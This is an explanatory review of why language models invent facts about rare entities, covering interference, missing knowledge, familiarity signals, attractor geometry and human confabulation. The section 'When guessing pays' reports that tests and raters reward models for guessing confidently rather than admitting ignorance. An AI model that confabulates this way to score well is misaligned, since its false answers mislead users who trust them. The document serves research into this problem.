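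DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures require extrapolating the curve far beyond the models used to fit it.

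### Signal and noise

Smith and colleagues explain the curve by superposition. A concept's signal grows with its frequency *f* in the training text, and the noise falls as the number of dimensions *N* available for facts increases. The model recalls the concept if

$$f^{\,b} > \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where *b* sets how quickly repetition strengthens the signal. A few concepts are very common and most are rare, so a larger *N* brings progressively rarer concepts above the threshold. If *N* grows as a power of model size and *f* as a power of the number of published works, the logarithm of the share of concepts recalled is a weighted sum of log *P* and log *S*. That share could exceed 1, so the researchers put its logarithm through the S-shaped function σ to keep quality between 0 and 1. They describe this last step as "motivated by but not derived from" superposition.

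In this account, 1/√*N* is the typical overlap between two random keys, but the total noise also depends on how many rivals there are, how strong they are and how closely their keys resemble the cue. The formula omits these three factors, which are the part of interference that matters most for a rare entity. A model that simply learns frequent facts first, and more of them when it is larger, could produce a similar curve without any interference.

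The number of published works is also an ambiguous measure. As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, it reflects both how often facts about a topic appear in a model's training data and how many such facts exist. Their task makes this ambiguity worse, because any real and relevant reference counts as correct. A model asked about health can choose from 8.5 million works, but a model asked about rural school dropout has to name ten of only 32. A large fan makes this task easier, as it did when Reder and Ross let people answer yes based on any related fact.

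Citation counts give better evidence that repetition strengthens a particular fact, because texts that cite a paper repeat its title and authors. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Across ten models, the larger ones could generally recall less-cited papers.

The errors suggest that many facts are partly stored. Of the references Llama 3.1 8B produced, 30% were fully verified and 42% were wholly unverified. Many of the rest were real papers with some wrong details. A model that gives a real title with the wrong year must have learned something about the paper. However, the scoring could not always distinguish such a case from an invented reference that happened to resemble a real one.

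Other errors look less like interference from similar facts. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. If the names had come from researchers in the same field, they should have differed from field to field. The model more probably used "Smith" so widely because the name is common in the training text as a whole.

### When the model never learned the fact

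A model cannot retrieve a fact that was missing from its training text, and Kalai and colleagues calculate how many errors this should cause. They consider arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where one person's gives no clue to another's. They use Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many of the birthdays in a text appear only once, many more probably do not appear at all. The share that appear once is an estimate of the share of future questions about unseen birthdays.

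If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. A base model is one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. The full result is that, with 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and *N* is now the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text. If *s* is 20% and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million.

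A calibrated base model has to make these errors because it imitates its training text. If a date nearly always follows the mention of a birthday in that text, the model will also give a date, even when it has no information about which date is right. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors but imitate the text poorly.

The proof does not involve overlapping storage. A model with a separate and perfect record of every fact in its training text would also make these errors if it were well calibrated. Interference is therefore not necessary for confabulation about rare entities.

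Interference could still contribute to confabulation about rare entities. The birthday result is part of a more general result that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. Missing facts can cause misclassification, and crosstalk that blurs two scholars together would too. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes an even more general proof, by Xu and colleagues, that no language model can avoid false answers on all possible inputs. That proof gives no reason to expect more false answers about obscure people than about famous ones.

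### When guessing pays

Missing knowledge explains why a model cannot give the right answer, but not why an assistant makes one up. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep guessing because tests reward it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten widely used tests examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know". The paper proposes that a test should state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction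 is nine points, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right would lose eight points on average.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, makes the same case. The pressure may come from training as well as tests. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate a model's answers during training often prefer confident ones, and the model learns to sound confident.

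OpenAI's published measurements for GPT-4 are consistent with this explanation. Before training with rewards, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, and afterwards they matched less well. But a reward for guessing applies to every uncertain question, so it does not explain why the right answer is missing or which false answer the model gives instead. Interference and guessing can therefore both contribute to the same error.

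### A familiar name without the fact

A well-trained assistant often says it doesn't know, so something in the model must separate the questions it answers from those it refuses. *Do I Know This Entity?* looked for this mechanism in Gemma 2, a family of small open models. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used sparse autoencoders to find directions in the model's internal vectors that were active for one group and not the other. One direction was active for LeBron James and another for Wilson Brown, an invented player. Misspelling Michael Jordan's name as "Michael Joordan" also activated the second direction.

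Strengthening the unknown-entity direction made the two-billion-parameter chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions. Removing that direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-entity direction made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, but on average reduced refusals only slightly. Both effects were weaker in the larger models tested.

The effect likely works through attention. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity direction, the heads that carry facts to the end of the question attended less to the name, even when the name belonged to a famous person. The signal therefore seems to act before the model has retrieved an answer.

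*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a similar arrangement in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but features that respond to familiar names such as Michael Jordan suppress this default. The model can give a false answer when those features become active even though it lacks the particular fact.

When asked to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, for example, the model gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. A failed familiarity signal can explain why the model answered, since his name was familiar, but its choice of a well-known paper from his field looks like interference. The researchers' method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so this mechanism may not cause every false answer.

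If familiarity with a name determines whether the model answers, the model should invent facts most often about moderately famous people, whose names appear often but whose individual facts do not. It should refuse questions about unknown people and answer correctly about celebrities. The other explanations do not predict this pattern. Kalai fits the middle group, because his name appears on many papers but his dissertation title appears in few places.

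Interference may affect the signal itself. If the signal works by comparing a name with everything in the weights, as global matching does, a new name that resembles many known ones could seem familiar. A model should then give more false answers about "Bergadena" than about "Loc_fcfb46ee", even if it has learned nothing about either.

### Patients who confabulate

In people with brain damage, confabulation also seems to involve failing to hold back an answer. Michael Kopelman distinguished two forms in 1987. In the provoked form, patients give false answers when tested on something they can't remember. Healthy people made similar errors when he tested them after a long delay, which suggests that a weak memory is enough to cause them. In the spontaneous form, patients volunteer false memories and sometimes act on them. This form usually occurs with frontal lobe damage.

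One patient of the neurologist Armin Schnider insisted that she had to feed her baby, although her child was over 30. In Schnider's account, a real memory comes to mind and the patient, because of brain damage, fails to recognise that it does not belong to the present. In 1996 he and his colleagues showed patients a series of pictures and asked which ones repeated. They later ran the test again with the same pictures and asked only about repeats within the new series. Patients with spontaneous confabulation wrongly accepted many pictures that they had seen only in the earlier run. This is a form of proactive interference, but other patients with severe memory loss did not show the same steep rise in errors.

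Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch attribute confabulation mainly to a broader failure of monitoring. They describe monitoring as a rapid feeling that a memory is right, followed by slower checks against what the person knows. In 2006 they and their colleagues reported that some patients who confused the two runs did not confabulate, so trouble placing memories in time cannot be the whole explanation.

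The experiments on Gemma and Claude weaken de Boer and colleagues' argument that a language model has no monitoring system to lose. Removing the unknown-entity direction from Gemma's weights resembles damage to such a system, since the altered model answered questions it would otherwise have refused. But people judge a memory after it has come to mind, whereas the signal in Gemma responds to the name and affects what the model retrieves. Chatbots that haven't been altered in this way also confabulate, even though their signal is intact.

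The errors also differ in content. The patient had once had a baby to feed, but the three dissertation titles never existed. Chatbot confabulation is closer to the provoked form.

### When no stored state is nearby

The last alternative explanation treats a stored fact as an attractor, a state towards which the model's internal vectors move, like a stored pattern in a Hopfield network. An attractor's basin is the region from which the vectors reach it. According to Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, a model confabulates about an unknown entity because it has no basin for that entity, so its internal state drifts and its last layer still turns that state into a confident answer.

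The researchers taught Qwen2.5-3B a five-digit code for each of 1,600 invented identifiers. For each identifier, they averaged the model's internal vectors over several wordings of the question to find the centre of its basin. They then measured how far the vector for a new question lay from the nearest centre. This distance was below 32 for identifiers the model had learned and above 104 for those it had not. A threshold on this distance could catch all the codes the model made up without rejecting a correct one. A threshold on the model's output uncertainty would have had to reject 99.5% of the correct answers to do the same.

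Part of this separation follows from how the measure works. Each learned identifier has a centre computed from questions about it, while unlearned identifiers have none. A question about a learned identifier would therefore lie close to that identifier's centre even if distance were unrelated to memory. Computing centres for unlearned identifiers in the same way would show how much of the difference comes from learning.

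Distance perfectly separated known from unknown answers on 196 ordinary factual questions, with no extra training. It did less well on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where it ranked a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one 86% of the time. Output uncertainty did so 66% of the time.

In 31 of 60 questions about unlearned identifiers, the model's state moved into the basin of a stored identifier while it wrote the code. This complicates the claim that no basin is involved, because capture by another fact's basin is a kind of interference. The model's output was more certain in these cases than in the 29 where its state kept drifting. The invented codes also matched stored codes 17 to 21 times as often as expected by chance. However, only about 16% of the matching codes belonged to the nearest stored identifier. Liang and colleagues attribute the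 other matches to a bias in the output layer.

Their material offers few chances to observe interference. Every code is arbitrary, so similar identifiers cannot jointly support one answer the way the three MIT scholars did.

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) uses the same vocabulary to argue nearly the opposite, that the false answer has a wide, stable basin and the correct path is fragile. Altering the internal state at a single step in one layer made correct answers false in 58% to 67% of cases. The reverse change corrected at most 29% of false answers, compared with about 10% that came out right without any change. The two papers study different situations. Liang and colleagues' model had never learned the missing codes, whereas *Trajectory Commitment* examines cases where a model sometimes answers correctly.

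A confident answer does not settle which situation a model is in. Across 12 models with up to 14 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues found that false answers became rarer with size but that a growing share of them came with near certainty. They trace this to the gap Δ between the scores of the two most likely tokens, which training keeps widening. The share of false answers given with near certainty was roughly

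$$C = e^{-5.9/\Delta}$$

If the average gap doubles from 3 to 6, this share rises from 14% to 37%. The output layer widens the gap for both known and unknown questions, so a model's answer can sound equally confident whether the model retrieved a competing fact or has nothing relevant stored.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Interference and missing knowledge are competing explanations for why the model doesn't produce the right answer. Guessing incentives and a failed familiarity signal explain why it answers at all. If the fact was never in the training text, interference can affect only which false answer the model gives.

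| Explanation | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| Interference | Wrong answers belong to entities with similar keys, and removing those entities from training reduces the errors |
| Fact never learned | No rewording or hint brings out the answer, and errors do not depend on similar entities |
| Guessing incentives | A penalty for mistakes makes the model abstain but does not change its best guess |
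| Failed familiarity signal | Invention peaks for familiar names with rare facts, and altering the signal stops it |
| No stored attractor | Distance from stored states predicts errors when names are equally familiar, and wrong answers have no link to the nearest stored entity |

The best existing evidence for interference comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who found that new facts about similar names damaged facts a model already knew. Rare facts need a different test because a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model ever stored the right one. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) examine a related question in cases where the prompt supports the right answer. They ask whether the model lacks the necessary knowledge or has it but follows a more prominent association.

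To test this for facts stored in the weights, researchers could train a model on text about invented people in which some facts appear a hundred times, some once and some never. Half of the people would have names similar to those of several famous people in the same text, and half would have names unlike any others. The most important comparison is how well the model recalls the facts that appear once. If it recalls them less well for people whose names resemble famous ones, interference is making rare facts harder to retrieve. If it recalls them equally badly in both groups, one appearance was probably too little for it to learn them. Questions about the facts that never appear would show whether a resemblance to famous names makes the model more willing to answer, and whether the answers it makes up are taken from facts about the famous people.
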